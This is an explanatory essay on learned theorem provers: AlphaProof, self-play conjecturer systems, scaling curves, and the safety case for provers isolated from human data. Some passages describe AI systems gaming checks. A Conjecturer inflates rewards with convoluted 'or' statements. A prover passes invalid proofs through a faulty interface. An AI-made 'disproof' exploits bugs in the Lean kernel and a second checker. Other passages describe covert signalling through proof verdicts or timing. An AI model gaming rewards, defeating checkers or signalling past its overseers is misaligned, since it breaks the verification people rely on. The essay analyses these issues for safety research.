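where γ is a constant. If γ is 0.99, a goal that needs one more tactic scores 1, and a goal that needs ten scores 0.91. When several goals remain, the search gives priority to the one that looks hardest, since the proof needs all of them.

The search uses these estimates to compare unfinished proofs. The network learns them from finished proofs, so a prover that has never proved anything has nothing to base them on. AlphaProof learned its first estimates from the human proofs in Mathlib.

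Proving is easier than playing in one respect, because a prover can take back any step, whereas AlphaZero has to commit to a move and then face the opponent's reply. AlphaProof therefore keeps one search tree for the whole attempt and can return to any part of it, and it needs to find only one proof.

### Which theorems matter

Lean can check a proof, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Like most provers, AlphaProof trains on problems written by people, who have therefore already made that choice. This works well for competition mathematics.

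An isolated prover would need to measure a theorem's importance from the proofs alone. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest valuing a theorem by how much it shortens other proofs. They also consider whether important theorems are hubs or bottlenecks in the network of all deductions. Ota and colleagues' system built a useful library of lemmas without human advice, but only in propositional logic, a very small field. Barkeshli and colleagues leave open whether such measures could identify the mathematics that interests people. Hubert and colleagues likewise leave mathematical taste to future research.

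### AlphaProof as a test of the analogy

In *DeepMind's latest*, an article about AlphaProof, Thomas Hubert describes the plan as learning mathematics like a game, through trial and error. AlphaProof itself learned in four stages, each of which used human knowledge.

The first stage was pretraining on 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. Hubert and colleagues call this an essential foundation for learning from the much smaller formal datasets. They removed all Lean code from the pretraining data to keep out formal solutions to the test problems. They report no results for a version without pretraining, so its contribution is unknown.

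In the second stage, the network learned to imitate the human-written proofs in Mathlib. This taught it Lean's syntax and gave it an initial estimate of how hard different goals are.

The third stage used AlphaZero's method: AlphaProof searched for proofs of the 80 million translated statements and trained on what it found. Throughout this stage, its success rate on new problems rose and it needed less search. By the end, it solved about 30% of a set of old IMO problems with only 300 search steps each, which earlier versions could not match even with far more search. This is the clearest evidence that AlphaZero's method carries over to proving. However, 10% of every training batch still came from the human proofs in Mathlib.

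The fourth stage applies only to problems that AlphaProof can't solve by searching. After seeing some of 791 example pairs, Gemini writes variants of the problem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas. A simpler program adds others by systematically changing the assumptions or the conclusion. The most promising variants are used to generate more, in up to 15 rounds, until there are hundreds of thousands. A copy of AlphaProof then trains on the variants and the original problem. The variants partly make up for the lack of an opponent, since many are easier than the original and some are likely to be at the right level of difficulty.

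Hubert and colleagues measured the gains from longer search and from variants on 258 old IMO problems outside geometry. The times are for one TPU:

| Computing per problem | Algebra | Number theory | Combinatorics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes of search | 44.8% | 38.6% | 11.2% |
| 12 hours of search | 53.1% | 61.3% | 13.5% |
| 50 days with variants | 67.9% | 70.3% | 17.6% |
| 500 days with variants | 72.6% | 75.7% | 20.3% |

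Longer search helped most in number theory, and variants helped most in algebra. Combinatorics stayed far behind throughout.

The same pattern appeared at the 2024 IMO. AlphaProof solved both algebra problems and the number theory problem, each after two to three days of practice on variants, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. The problems it solved included the hardest of the year, which only five contestants solved. AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem, bringing the combined score to 28 out of 42, one point below a gold medal.

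Even here, AlphaProof relied partly on a language model. Some problems required an answer as well as a proof, and Gemini generated 500 candidate answers for each. AlphaProof then tried to disprove the wrong ones. It disproved 99% and 98% of them for two of the problems it solved, but only 7% for the hardest.

The main parts of the system divide as follows:

| Part of AlphaProof | Where it comes from |
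|---|---|
| One network for both moves and values | AlphaZero |
| Tree search | AlphaZero, with changes for split goals and free-text tactics |
| Training on its own successes | AlphaZero |
| Starting weights | Human code, mathematical text and Mathlib proofs |
| Practice problems | Human problems, which Gemini translated |
| Variants of hard problems | Mostly Gemini |
| Definitions, theorems and tactics | Mathlib and AlphaProof's developers |

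Like AlphaGo Master, AlphaProof started from human examples and then improved through its own experience. Nobody appears to have published a Lean counterpart of AlphaGo Zero, which would use AlphaProof's training loop but start from random weights.

### The case for expecting the same pattern

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, has made the best-known argument that learning from experience will again overtake learning from human data. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that AI systems in mathematics, coding and science have nearly used up the human data that could still improve them. They add that imitation can't produce theorems nobody has thought of, and that a system that keeps improving will outgrow any fixed method of generating artificial data. They conclude that the data has to come from the system's own experience and improve as it does.

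They see AlphaProof as an early success, and say it began with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more. They also doubt that human language is the best medium for thought, and expect that a system could find better ways to reason by itself. They cite as evidence that AlphaProof's proofs are quite unlike those of human mathematicians.

Silver and Sutton describe AlphaProof without mentioning the 300 billion tokens of pretraining or the human origin of the practice problems. These omissions matter more for isolated provers than for their own argument, which doesn't require systems to start from nothing. They write that a small amount of human data may support a large amount of independent learning, so their claims about experience are compatible with pretraining every prover on text.

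Silver has since put the point more strongly. In a 2026 WIRED interview, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, he calls human data "a kind of fossil fuel that has provided an amazing shortcut" and compares systems that learn for themselves to a renewable fuel. He expects attempts to reach superintelligence through language models to fail. In an NVIDIA announcement, he says researchers have largely solved the easier problem of AI, which is building systems that know what people know.

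Silver's new company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning (Fortune, 2026). Its work could eventually provide a much better test than AlphaProof, though perhaps not in mathematics. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates an 18% chance that Ineffable's first result will be in mathematics, a 33% chance that it will be in games or other simulated environments, and a 23% chance that there will be no result by the end of 2028.

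### The case against

Silver and Sutton concede that game-playing programs never progressed from closed problems with exact rewards to open-ended ones. Proving a given theorem is a closed problem because Lean can check every attempt, but choosing which theorems to practice on is open-ended, and a prover that starts from axioms has to do both.

Barkeshli and colleagues describe human mathematics as a small ribbon within everything that is provable. They think its shape probably depends partly on historical accidents, as the course of evolution does. If they are right, a prover that practices only on its own theorems could become very good at mathematics nobody has asked about and still do badly on human problems. A Go program doesn't have this problem, because it practices the same game its opponents play.

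This objection is much weaker when people supply the statements, because a prover with no knowledge of the world can still train on them. The HOList prover that trained on human theorems without their proofs came within 3.6 percentage points of the version that also had the proofs.

Human data is also less harmful in proving than in Go. Even the best Go players make mistakes, and a program that imitates them learns those mistakes, which can limit how well it plays. Silver and colleagues gave this limit as a reason to avoid human games. But Lean has checked every proof in Mathlib, so a prover that imitates those proofs learns only valid steps. Some of the proofs may be clumsy, and the library covers only part of mathematics, but a prover can overcome both limits by practicing after it has learned from people. It therefore has less to gain than a Go program from skipping human examples.

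The experiments so far fit this view. In Go, the self-taught network overtook the human-trained one within a day. On HOList, the prover that learned without human proofs was still behind when training ended. In geometry, the network that started from random weights caught up with the pretrained one but did not pass it. The two proving experiments used far less compute than AlphaProof, so they don't rule out provers trained from scratch overtaking the others with more compute.

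Language models have also done very well in mathematics since April 2025, when Silver and Sutton wrote that AlphaProof had eclipsed systems centered on human data. That summer, Google DeepMind and OpenAI announced gold-medal results at the IMO with language models, and a few months later several AI systems had nearly saturated Putnam-level problems, as Barkeshli and colleagues recount. These results are consistent with Silver and Sutton's claim, which was only that progress from imitating human data alone was slowing. The best reasoning models also practice by trial and error after pretraining, and Silver and Sutton cite one of them, from DeepSeek, in support of their view. These successes are good evidence for combining human text with practice and give developers little reason to try practice alone.

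## Experiments and theory on scaling self-play for proofs

A prover trained from scratch could catch up through practice only if practice kept improving it long after the early gains. When several groups let provers practice for longer than usual, the provers kept improving, but more and more slowly as they ran out of useful problems. Adding a second network that invents new problems delays the slowdown, although in long runs that network tends to drift toward complicated problems that teach the prover nothing. All of these provers except Minimo, which ran for only five rounds, started from human text. The others' results show how far a pretrained prover can improve itself, but they do not show whether practice can make up for having no human knowledge.

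### Longer practice on existing theorems

HyperTree Proof Search shows that a prover can improve without any new theorems. Lample and colleagues first trained a network on human proofs in Metamath, and it proved 65.4% of the validation theorems with 32 attempts at each. Online training then raised this to 82.6%. Online training resembles expert iteration but has no separate rounds. Many copies of the prover search for proofs while the network trains on what they find, and the copies fetch its latest weights every five minutes. When they fetched weights less often, the prover improved more slowly and ended up weaker.

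The jump from 65.4% to 82.6% overstates what the prover learned, because the second figure is a cumulative rate and the prover had practiced on the statements of these validation theorems, though without seeing their proofs. On test theorems it had not practiced on, its score with 32 attempts rose from 61.2% to 72.4%, which is still a large gain. Extra attempts do not explain this gain. In a smaller experiment on the validation theorems, a prover with fixed weights leveled off at 66%, while one that kept learning exceeded 74% with the same number of attempts.

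Lample and colleagues also built a simple environment for equations and inequalities, in which a program generates random theorems with proofs. The network soon proved all of these. It then tried 160 identities of the kind found in mathematics books, but proved at most 36% of them, however many attempts it made. After practicing on the identities themselves, it had proved 91.3% of them. One proof, of sinh(x/2) = sinh(x)/√(2(1 + cosh x)), took 82 steps. The random theorems were much easier than the identities, so to keep improving, the network needed problems that people had chosen.

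Which proofs the network learned from mattered almost as much. In a smaller run on the identities, it reached 40.6% when it trained on every proof it had found for each goal, and 78.1% when it trained on only the shortest.

In Lean, longer practice carried over poorly to new problems. The sevenfold increase in computing let the prover solve 29 more of its 327 practice problems, but only about four more miniF2F test problems. Lample and colleagues concluded that searching for proofs of existing theorems would probably not supply enough data in the long run, and provers would need automatically generated theorems.

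### A conjecturer and a prover

Kefan Dong and Tengyu Ma built such a system in 2025, the Self-play Theorem Prover (STP). Its two networks, a conjecturer and a prover, both start from pretrained language models. The conjecturer receives a theorem, its proof and a lemma from that proof, and writes a related theorem (Chen and Li, 2026, *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*). According to *Bourbaki* (2025), the conjecturer is meant to produce statements just beyond the prover's current ability. The prover attempts these and the original training theorems, and learns from both by expert iteration. As the prover improves, the conjectures get harder, much as a self-play opponent in Go gets stronger.

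However, the conjecturer is less reliable than a Go opponent. *LeanConjecturer* (2025) reports that STP's conjectures tended to concentrate on a few topics even when the starting theorems were varied, and that the constantly changing data made training unstable. Dong and Ma also needed hand-written filters to remove inelegant conjectures.

### Why long runs degrade

Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), including Dong and Ma, studied this problem in much longer runs in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They used a fixed set of 3,323 machine-translated Lean problems, having removed those that existing provers solved easily. Their prover, the Solver, starts as the 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Prover-V2. In each round it makes eight attempts at every problem. For each problem it has never solved, a second copy of the model, the Conjecturer, writes a related but simpler problem,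 which the Solver also attempts eight times. The Solver then trains on its correct proofs, except those for problems it solves more than half the time.

The Conjecturer earns a reward for problems that are hard but solvable. If the Solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the reward is 1 − s. The reward is zero if every attempt fails or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of that round. A conjecture that the Solver proves once in eight attempts earns 7/8, the maximum.

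A Conjecturer trained on this reward alone eventually exploited the fact that a statement can be hard to prove for uninteresting reasons. After the system had made about 4 million attempts, the Conjecturer began to write conclusions that joined many claims with "or". Conjectures of this form came to make up more than 80% of its output, compared with less than 10% of the original problems, and its conclusions grew to nearly ten times the usual length. Such statements probably lower the success rate because the Solver has to work out which of the claims to prove. The Conjecturer was supplying far more solvable problems than before, but they did little to help the Solver with the original ones.

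Bailey and colleagues therefore added a third copy of the model, the Guide, which scores each conjecture. It rates the conjecture's relevance to the unsolved problem from 0 to 5, the complexity of its conclusion from 0 to 4, and its redundancy as 1 if it has unnecessary assumptions and 0 otherwise. A complexity of 3 or 4 makes the whole score zero. In all other cases the score is

$$\text{relevance} + (2 - \text{complexity}) + (1 - \text{redundancy})$$

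and the Conjecturer's reward is this score times the reward for difficulty. Suppose the Solver proves a conjecture in two of eight attempts, and the Guide rates its relevance 4, its complexity 1 and its redundancy 0. The Guide's score is 6 and the reward is 0.75 × 6 = 4.5. If the Conjecturer adds several unrelated alternatives to the conclusion, the complexity rises to 3 and the reward falls to zero. Without the Guide, both versions would earn 0.75 at the same success rate.

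With the Guide, conjectures stayed about as long as the original problems and used "or" about as often. For one unsolved problem about the sides of a triangle, the Conjecturer late in training proposed the same kind of problem with the sides in a given order of length, which is one of the cases a proof has to cover. Without the Guide, the Conjecturer produced a convoluted string of alternatives from the same problem.

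The Guide brings in human judgment. Bailey and colleagues wrote its instructions by repeatedly reading generated problems and looking for flaws, and trained it on 2,048 sample ratings from GPT-4.1 mini. An isolated prover could replace part of this judgment with a program that counts the alternatives in a conclusion and tests whether an assumption is redundant by removing it and rechecking the proof. Relevance is harder to judge. Bailey and colleagues suggest that a future Guide could learn from which conjectures were soon followed by a solution to the original problem, and that signal would not require any human text.

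### The measured scaling

To compare long runs, Bailey and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of the original problems that the Solver had proved at least once:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

C is the number of attempts, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the number of attempts at which the score is halfway between R₀ and A, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

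The fitted ceiling was 67.1% for the full system and 65.5% without the Guide. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the original problems, with no conjectures, had solved 59.5% after 4 million attempts, leaving 1,346 unsolved. The full system solved almost 10% of those 1,346, though it had about 8 million attempts. It overtook STP after about 1 million attempts.

The ceilings are less certain than the measured scores. When Bailey and colleagues refitted the curve to random halves of the data, the ceiling varied with a standard deviation of 1.1%, and leaving out the last 30% of the run lowered it by 1.6%. The difference of 1.6 points between the runs with and without the Guide is therefore weak evidence about where they would end up. But the full system was ahead throughout, and both versions did much better than the run without conjectures. Some of the remaining problems may also be impossible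 to prove, because the language model the researchers used to remove false statements could have missed some.

After 6.3 million attempts in total, the 7-billion-parameter Solver had solved more of the problems than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solves with four attempts at each. The comparison is unequal because the Solver had made well over a thousand attempts at each problem and had trained on its successes. The result shows what a small model can achieve by practicing on a known set of problems, but it is weak evidence of how the model would perform on new ones.

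Two simpler versions of the Conjecturer show that it needs to see the unsolved problems and to keep learning. When it wrote problems without seeing the unsolved ones, the Solver did no better than with no conjectures. When it saw the unsolved problems but did not learn, its conjectures helped until the Solver had mastered the kinds of problem it could write. AlphaProof similarly relies on a fixed Gemini model to write the variants it trains on.

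The Solver can also cause the loop to fail. When trained with CISPO, a common reinforcement learning method, it soon gave nearly the same answer every time. Its eight attempts at a problem then tended to all succeed or all fail. Neither outcome earns the Conjecturer a reward, so the Conjecturer stopped learning, and the final result was no better than with CISPO alone.

Even this run was small compared with AlphaProof. It generated a little over 6 billion tokens. Generating and training on that many tokens with a 7-billion-parameter network takes roughly 3 × 10^20 FLOPs, about as much as NanoProof's whole budget. AlphaProof's practice phase had access to about 20,000 times as much compute. The fitted ceiling may therefore apply more to this system than to self-play in general.

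The system in these experiments began with a great deal of human knowledge. It started from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is built on a language model and had already trained extensively on Lean. Before any self-play, the Conjecturer could produce a statement in the right format about half the time. The experiments are good evidence that a pretrained prover can improve itself well beyond what ordinary reinforcement learning achieves, but they do not show that self-play could have supplied the prover's initial knowledge.

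### Theorems as a graph

Chen and Li ask under what conditions a conjecturer and a prover can keep improving. Their answer is purely mathematical. They treat theorems as points in a graph and join two with an edge if every prover of a given type has a similar chance of proving either one.

Suppose we count a theorem as mastered when at least half of the prover's attempts succeed. Chen and Li assume that the prover's success rate on a neighboring theorem is lower by at most half that threshold, so it is at least 25%. Sixteen attempts at the neighbor then have a 99% chance of producing a proof. The prover trains on that proof, masters the neighbor, and can move on to the neighbor's neighbors. They also assume that the prover starts with some known proofs, that training works on most of the theorems it covers, and that the conjecturer can list any theorem's neighbors.

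One example, from cryptography, uses a number system in which every element is a power of g. Each theorem says that a particular element h equals g^z for some z, and the proof is the exponent z. For the theorem about h × g, a prover can divide by g, prove the theorem about h, and add 1 to the exponent. Neighboring theorems are therefore about equally hard for a prover that can use this trick.

Success on neighbors is not enough for fast growth. In this example every theorem has only two neighbors, so a prover that starts from one theorem can add only two per round. Chen and Li prove that growth is exponential if every finite set of theorems has enough edges leading out of it. In the simplest case, where the conjecturer picks neighbors at random, the condition is

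$$\text{edge ends in the set} \le \kappa \times \text{edges leaving the set}$$

for some fixed number κ. If every theorem has four neighbors and the graph branches like a tree without ever rejoining, κ is 2, so at least half of the edge ends in any finite set lead to something new. Along a single line of theorems, no fixed κ works, because a set of any length has only two ways out.

After t rounds, the number of mastered theorems is, with high probability, at least a constant times

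$$\left(\frac{1 - \varepsilon}{1 - 1/(2\kappa^2)}\right)^{2t}$$

where ε is the share of the training theorems that the prover fails to master. With κ = 2 and ε = 5%, this lower bound grows by 18% per round and doubles about every four rounds. With κ = 5, it grows only if ε is below 2%, and at ε = 1% it grows by just 2% per round. Poorly connected mathematics thus requires more accurate training and still gives slower growth. The formula also counts rounds and not computing, and in the worst case later rounds need many more samples, because the method discards conjectures that the prover cannot prove.

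### A graph with a bottleneck

A small invented graph shows how growth can stop. Five theorems, A1 to A5, have proofs by algebra, and five others, B1 to B5, have proofs by induction. Within each group, every theorem is a neighbor of every other. A5 can also be proved by induction, and it has one extra edge, to B1. A prover starts with A1 and adds one theorem at a time:

| Mastered theorems | Edge ends | Edges leading out | Share leading out |
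|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 4 | 100% |
| A1 and A2 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| A1 to A3 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| A1 to A4 | 16 | 4 | 25% |
| A1 to A5 | 21 | 1 | 5% |
| A1 to A5, and B1 | 26 | 4 | 15% |

Once the prover has mastered all the algebra theorems, only the edge from A5 to B1 leads to a theorem it hasn't mastered. A conjecturer that picks a random mastered theorem and then a random neighbor has a 1/5 × 1/5 = 4% chance of finding that edge, so it needs 25 tries on average. With 100 theorems in each group, the chance falls to 1 in 10,000.

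Growth slows in both cases but does not stop, because the edge exists. Now suppose skill in algebra does not help with B1, so the prover's success rate on it is zero. Then the edge disappears, and the prover stays at five theorems however long it practices.

Whether such an edge exists depends on the type of prover. A pretrained language model has been trained on text about both algebra and induction, so theorems that are far apart for an isolated network may be close together for a pretrained one. If so, the same self-play method could keep working for a pretrained prover and stall for an isolated one. This is an inference from the definitions, and Chen and Li do not compare the two types.

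The graph also helps explain artificial complexity. A theorem about a sum of ten numbers has neighbors about sums of eleven and twelve, and a conjecturer can produce such variants forever. The number of mastered theorems keeps rising, but they all use the same idea. Minimo's long but shallow identities in group theory and the chains of alternatives in Bailey and colleagues' runs look like examples.

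Chen and Li propose to value variety instead, by counting all the theorems within a few steps of a mastered one. By this measure, six mastered theorems spread over two clusters count for more than six in one cluster. Their improved conjecturer looks ahead from each neighbor and favors those that lead to different parts of the graph. If each theorem has 99 neighbors in its own cluster and one in each of four other clusters, a random choice leaves the cluster about 4% of the time, while the improved conjecturer leaves it about 80% of the time.

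In principle, this method needs no human text, which makes it attractive for isolated provers. But it needs a way to list a theorem's neighbors, and nobody knows how to do that for real mathematics without a language model. The theory also doesn't cover combining results, which Chen and Li list as a limitation. The conjecturer in their model works from one theorem at a time, so it can't combine "X implies Y" and "Y implies Z" to conclude that X implies Z, as a mathematician can.

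### Self-play from random weights

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) start with no human text. One small network, the generator, writes short computer programs, and a second, the learner, tries to predict each byte of the programs' output. Both networks start from random weights. The programming language has eight basic instructions and ten shortcuts, and every string of symbols is a valid program, so even an untrained generator produces usable data.

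Cowsik and colleagues first considered rewarding the generator for output that was hard to predict. This has much the same weakness as rewarding a conjecturer for difficulty, since a program can always make its output harder by adding random bytes. They chose a reward that measures whether an output builds on what the learner has been learning:

$$r = \left|\left\langle \nabla L(y),\; P \odot (\theta_{\text{past}} - \theta_{\text{now}}) \right\rangle\right|$$

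The term ∇L(y) measures how the learner's error on the output y depends on each of its weights. The difference θ_past − θ_now measures how the weights have changed over the second half of training so far, and P rescales each weight's contribution. Output that the learner has already mastered gives a reward near zero because little error is left to correct. Random output also gives little reward, because it pushes the weights in directions unrelated to their recent progress.

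The generator found programs for the Fibonacci numbers and for quadratic and cubic sequences within 512 rounds. Cowsik and colleagues found none of these among 164 million randomly written programs.

They then tested the learner on natural data that it had never seen, including text, images, music and Metamath's main library. Its error L fell predictably with the amount of computing C:

$$L(C) = E + A\,C^{-b}$$

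For Metamath, b is 0.129, so ten times as much compute removes about 26% of the error above the floor E. Halving that part of the error takes about 215 times as much compute. For comparison, the paper cites an exponent of 0.17 from earlier work that trained directly on mathematical data.

Correct rewards accounted for about a quarter of self-play's improvement over training on random programs, and the rest came from the procedure as a whole. A learner with 1 million parameters needed 3.38 bits per byte on Metamath after self-play and 7.39 after training on random programs, while blind guessing needs 8. When Cowsik and colleagues shuffled the rewards among the programs, the learner still reached 4.39. They also chose some training settings by checking the error on text and DNA, so natural data slightly influenced the result.

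This is still very far from proving theorems, because the learner only predicts the next byte of the Metamath library and does not construct or check proofs. At 3.38 bits per byte, it gives a typical ten-byte stretch of the library a probability of roughly one in 15 billion, while a prover has to get whole steps exactly right. All the networks had fewer than 25 million parameters. The GPT-f experiments showed that prediction error is only a rough guide to proving ability.

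Self-play in this experiment is more promising as a source of starting weights. Cowsik and colleagues also trained a network on sound recordings after self-play. It needed 320 million tokens to finish learning, compared with 496 million when training started from random weights, though the difference in final error was small. They did not count the compute used for self-play. Nobody appears to have tested self-play weights as a starting point for training on formal proofs.

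The floor E matters most for a forecast. Cowsik and colleagues distinguish general patterns, such as copying and recursion, from facts about a particular world or dataset. Self-play can supply the patterns but not the facts, so they expect a learner without natural data to have a higher floor. In mathematics, those facts might include which definitions people use and which lemmas they find helpful. If a prover needs such facts to do well on human problems, more self-play would bring it closer to the floor but would not lower the floor.

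### Forecasting a crossing point

To predict whether an isolated prover will overtake a pretrained one, researchers would need to know how each prover's score on the same test rises with compute. The best pretrained provers have almost no room left to improve on miniF2F, and an isolated prover would probably start near zero on PutnamBench, so a suitable test would have to cover a wide range of difficulty.

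The existing curves are not such a pair. Bailey and colleagues measured a pretrained prover on its own practice problems, while Cowsik and colleagues measured an isolated network that predicts bytes. Minimo's results cover five rounds and a few dozen textbook exercises.

An invented example shows why a few early measurements would not be enough. Let n be the number of tenfold increases in computing above 10^20 FLOPs, including any pretraining. Suppose the pretrained prover's odds of solving a problem are 0.25 × 1.6^n and the isolated prover's are 0.02 × 3^n. The isolated prover starts far behind, but its odds rise faster. The two are equal when

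$$\left(\frac{3}{1.6}\right)^n = \frac{0.25}{0.02} = 12.5$$

which gives n ≈ 4.0, so the isolated prover takes the lead at about 10^24 FLOPs.

Now suppose instead that the isolated prover can never solve more than 40% of the problems. Its score is 40% × u/(1 + u), with u = 0.05 × 3.5^n. All the scores in this table are invented:

| Total computing (FLOPs) | Pretrained | Isolated, no ceiling below 100% | Isolated, ceiling of 40% |
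|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 20.0% | 2.0% | 1.9% |
| 10^21 | 28.6% | 5.7% | 6.0% |
| 10^22 | 39.0% | 15.3% | 15.2% |
| 10^23 | 50.6% | 35.1% | 27.3% |
| 10^24 | 62.1% | 61.8% | 35.3% |
| 10^25 | 72.4% | 82.9% | 38.5% |

In the first three rows of the table, the two versions of the isolated prover differ by at most 0.3 points, or one or two problems on a test of 500. Over that range, both versions improve by a larger factor than the pretrained prover with each tenfold increase in computing. Yet only one version ever overtakes the pretrained prover, at about 10^24 FLOPs.

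At 10^23 FLOPs, the two curves are 7.8 points apart. On a test of 500 problems, the standard error at that level is about 2 points, so one more measurement would probably show which curve is right. In practice, nobody would know the ceiling in advance, and a ceiling of 80% would take much more compute to detect than one of 40%.

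## What the gap means for using isolated provers in safety work

Nobody can yet tell whether more compute would bring isolated provers level with those built on language models. For now, anyone who wants safety proofs has to choose between a weak prover with no information about people and a strong one trained on a great deal of it. For most theorems the strong one looks like the better choice, because a proof checker can verify a proof regardless of what produced it. Isolation removes some risks, but it helps least with specifications, where safety proofs seem most likely to go wrong.

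### The case for isolation

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, argue that safety researchers should put more work into AI systems that do not model people. Their main reason is that audits of such systems' work are more reliable. Suppose an AI system designs a transit network, and engineers inspect the design and approve of it. If the system knows nothing about people, the engineers' approval is fair evidence that the design is good. If it has learned what people approve of, it may have found a design that only looks good, so their approval is no longer an independent test. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past papers for an exam, and say that the higher the score, the less it reveals about the student's knowledge of the subject.

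They also worry that a system that can predict people's mistakes will more easily hide its activity, get around security measures or mislead its operators. Programming errors become more dangerous too. A bug that reverses a system's goal is probably more harmful if the goal was to satisfy human preferences than if it was to solve puzzles.

Theorem proving does not require knowledge of people. It suits isolation better than tasks that people have to grade, because graders' judgments contain information about the graders.

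Two later proposals for making AI safe through proofs require only that the proofs be checked. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes that powerful hardware run only programs that come with a proof that they meet a specification. AI may write the program and the proof, but people keep control of the specification, and AI has no part in writing the checker. Tegmark and Omohundro expect language models to do much of the writing and stress that a proof is valid whether or not the AI that wrote it shares human goals.

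*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a broader framework in which a world model predicts the effects of an AI system's actions, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The framework is explicitly neutral about how developers build and contain the AI system.

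Tegmark and Omohundro overstate how much provers had achieved alone when they write that learned provers could already prove 82.6% of Metamath's theorems "with no human input whatsoever". That figure comes from HyperTree Proof Search, which had first learned from mathematics papers and human proofs. The mistake does not weaken their proposal, which allows provers to learn from anything.

### Why a checker may make isolation unnecessary

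The validity of a formal proof depends only on its symbols, so the same proof is equally good whether it comes from an isolated network or from a language model with a deep understanding of human psychology. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a Metamath checker written in only 300 lines of Python, which a person can read in full. Knowing what people approve of does not help a prover get a false proof past such a program, so the worry about audits is much weaker for formal proofs.

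People can run the prover on a sealed machine, pass its output to the checker, and look only at the verdict, not the proof. Even if a prover deliberately chose which of 1,000 theorems to prove, the pattern of successes and failures would carry at most 1,000 bits, the equivalent of 125 characters of ordinary text. Operators would also have to release all the verdicts at a fixed time so that the prover could not signal through its speed.

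Isolation also reduces safety in one respect. When a prover fails, its operators get no guarantee, and they cannot tell whether the design is unsafe or the theorem is too hard for the prover. ViaLean, the best symbolic prover, solves half of miniF2F, while the best provers built on language models solve all or nearly all of the much harder PutnamBench. A stronger prover would certify more safe designs and find more flaws in unsafe ones.

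What information a prover contains matters little if the checker is sound, people interpret the theorem correctly, and only the verdict leaves the machine. The case for isolation therefore depends on how often these conditions fail.

### Faults in the checker

NanoProof's 12 invalid proofs show that even a small prover with no training in attacking software can get past a faulty check. In one of the 12 problems, f is an invertible function with f(t) = 5t − 12 for every t, and the task is to prove that if f(x + 1) = f⁻¹(x), then x = 47/24. The claim is true, but NanoProof's four-line proof has a gap that Lean cannot fill. Lean rejects the proof when checking it as a whole, but the interface ran the tactics one at a time and reported success.

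Search alone can explain this. A program that tries thousands of tactics and keeps whatever the interface accepts will find flaws in the interface as well as valid proofs. If invalid proofs that exploit those flaws enter the training data, expert iteration trains the network to produce more of them. This requires no knowledge of people or computers, so isolation does not prevent it.

The interface's maintainers fixed the fault by checking the whole proof after every tactic. This stopped the false proofs, but it also rejected valid proofs that split into branches, because the other branches counted as unfinished when each branch was checked. Kripner and Straka instead check only the piece that each tactic adds.

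A fault in the kernel is more serious, because the final check depends on it. In July 2026, a researcher used AI to produce a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which Lean accepted. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Lean's creator explains in de Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, that the kernel failed to check certain parameters that a definition accepts but never uses. A malformed expression there could lead to a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

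A second checker, nanoda, also accepted the disproof. It did check those parameters, but the version in use had an unrelated fault, which the hidden expression also triggered. Nanoda's developer had fixed that fault a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. The researcher thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen the report about nanoda. If it had, its knowledge of the world helped it defeat both checkers, which an isolated prover could hardly have done.

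An isolated prover with a fixed list of tactics could not have exploited the Lean fault, because doing so takes metaprogramming, in which a program sends definitions directly to the kernel. But operators can restrict a language model's output to the same list of tactics without removing its knowledge. De Moura warns against relying on such restrictions, because an attacker could also tamper with Lean's files or memory. The kernel has to reject bad definitions by itself.

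Lean has a tool called Comparator for checking untrusted proofs. According to Lean's documentation, the user fixes the theorem's statement and the permitted axioms, and can add nanoda as a second checker. Lean's release note (2026) for the July fix warns that the fault could be exploited even through Comparator. Six days earlier, another Lean release note (2026) had described a different kernel fault, found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, that did not affect Comparator.

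In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) doubts that second checkers are worthwhile. Paulson, who created Isabelle, knew of no case in which one had caught an error that the main kernel missed. Paulson sees the underlying problem as the design of systems such as Lean, which store complete proofs and put too much into the kernel, whereas older systems let only a few basic rules create theorems. Two days later, de Moura reported that a researcher at OpenAI had used a security-focused AI to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that the second checker nanoda caught every one it found. Experts had gone looking for these faults, and no one had relied on a false proof because of them, but the results suggest that a second checker does help.

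How much a second checker helps depends on the prover. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one faulty proof in a thousand. If their faults are unrelated, both accept only one in a million. This estimate assumes that the errors are accidental. It no longer applies if a model has information about both checkers and can search for a proof that exploits faults in both, as the Collatz disproof did.

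Checkers have improved quickly since July. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that can all recheck the same proof. One of them, con-leche, comes with a proof that everything it accepts is true in a model of set theory, assuming that set theory is consistent. This rules out mistakes like the one in July, as long as the software that compiles and runs con-leche works correctly. To guard against faults in that software, the developers also made a version in another language, Rust. The language model Claude wrote con-leche and its consistency proof under close expert supervision.

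The surrounding software has faults. Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, got Lean to mark a very short, meaningless proof of the theorem as correct. This was caused by a bug in the code that extracts part of a string, and the bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. Ilunga found it while testing GPT-5.6 on code review.

Strong models make such faults easier for both attackers and defenders to find. An isolated prover would be much less likely to exploit the obscure ones, which is probably the best remaining argument for isolation when the output is only a proof.

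### Valid proofs of the wrong statement

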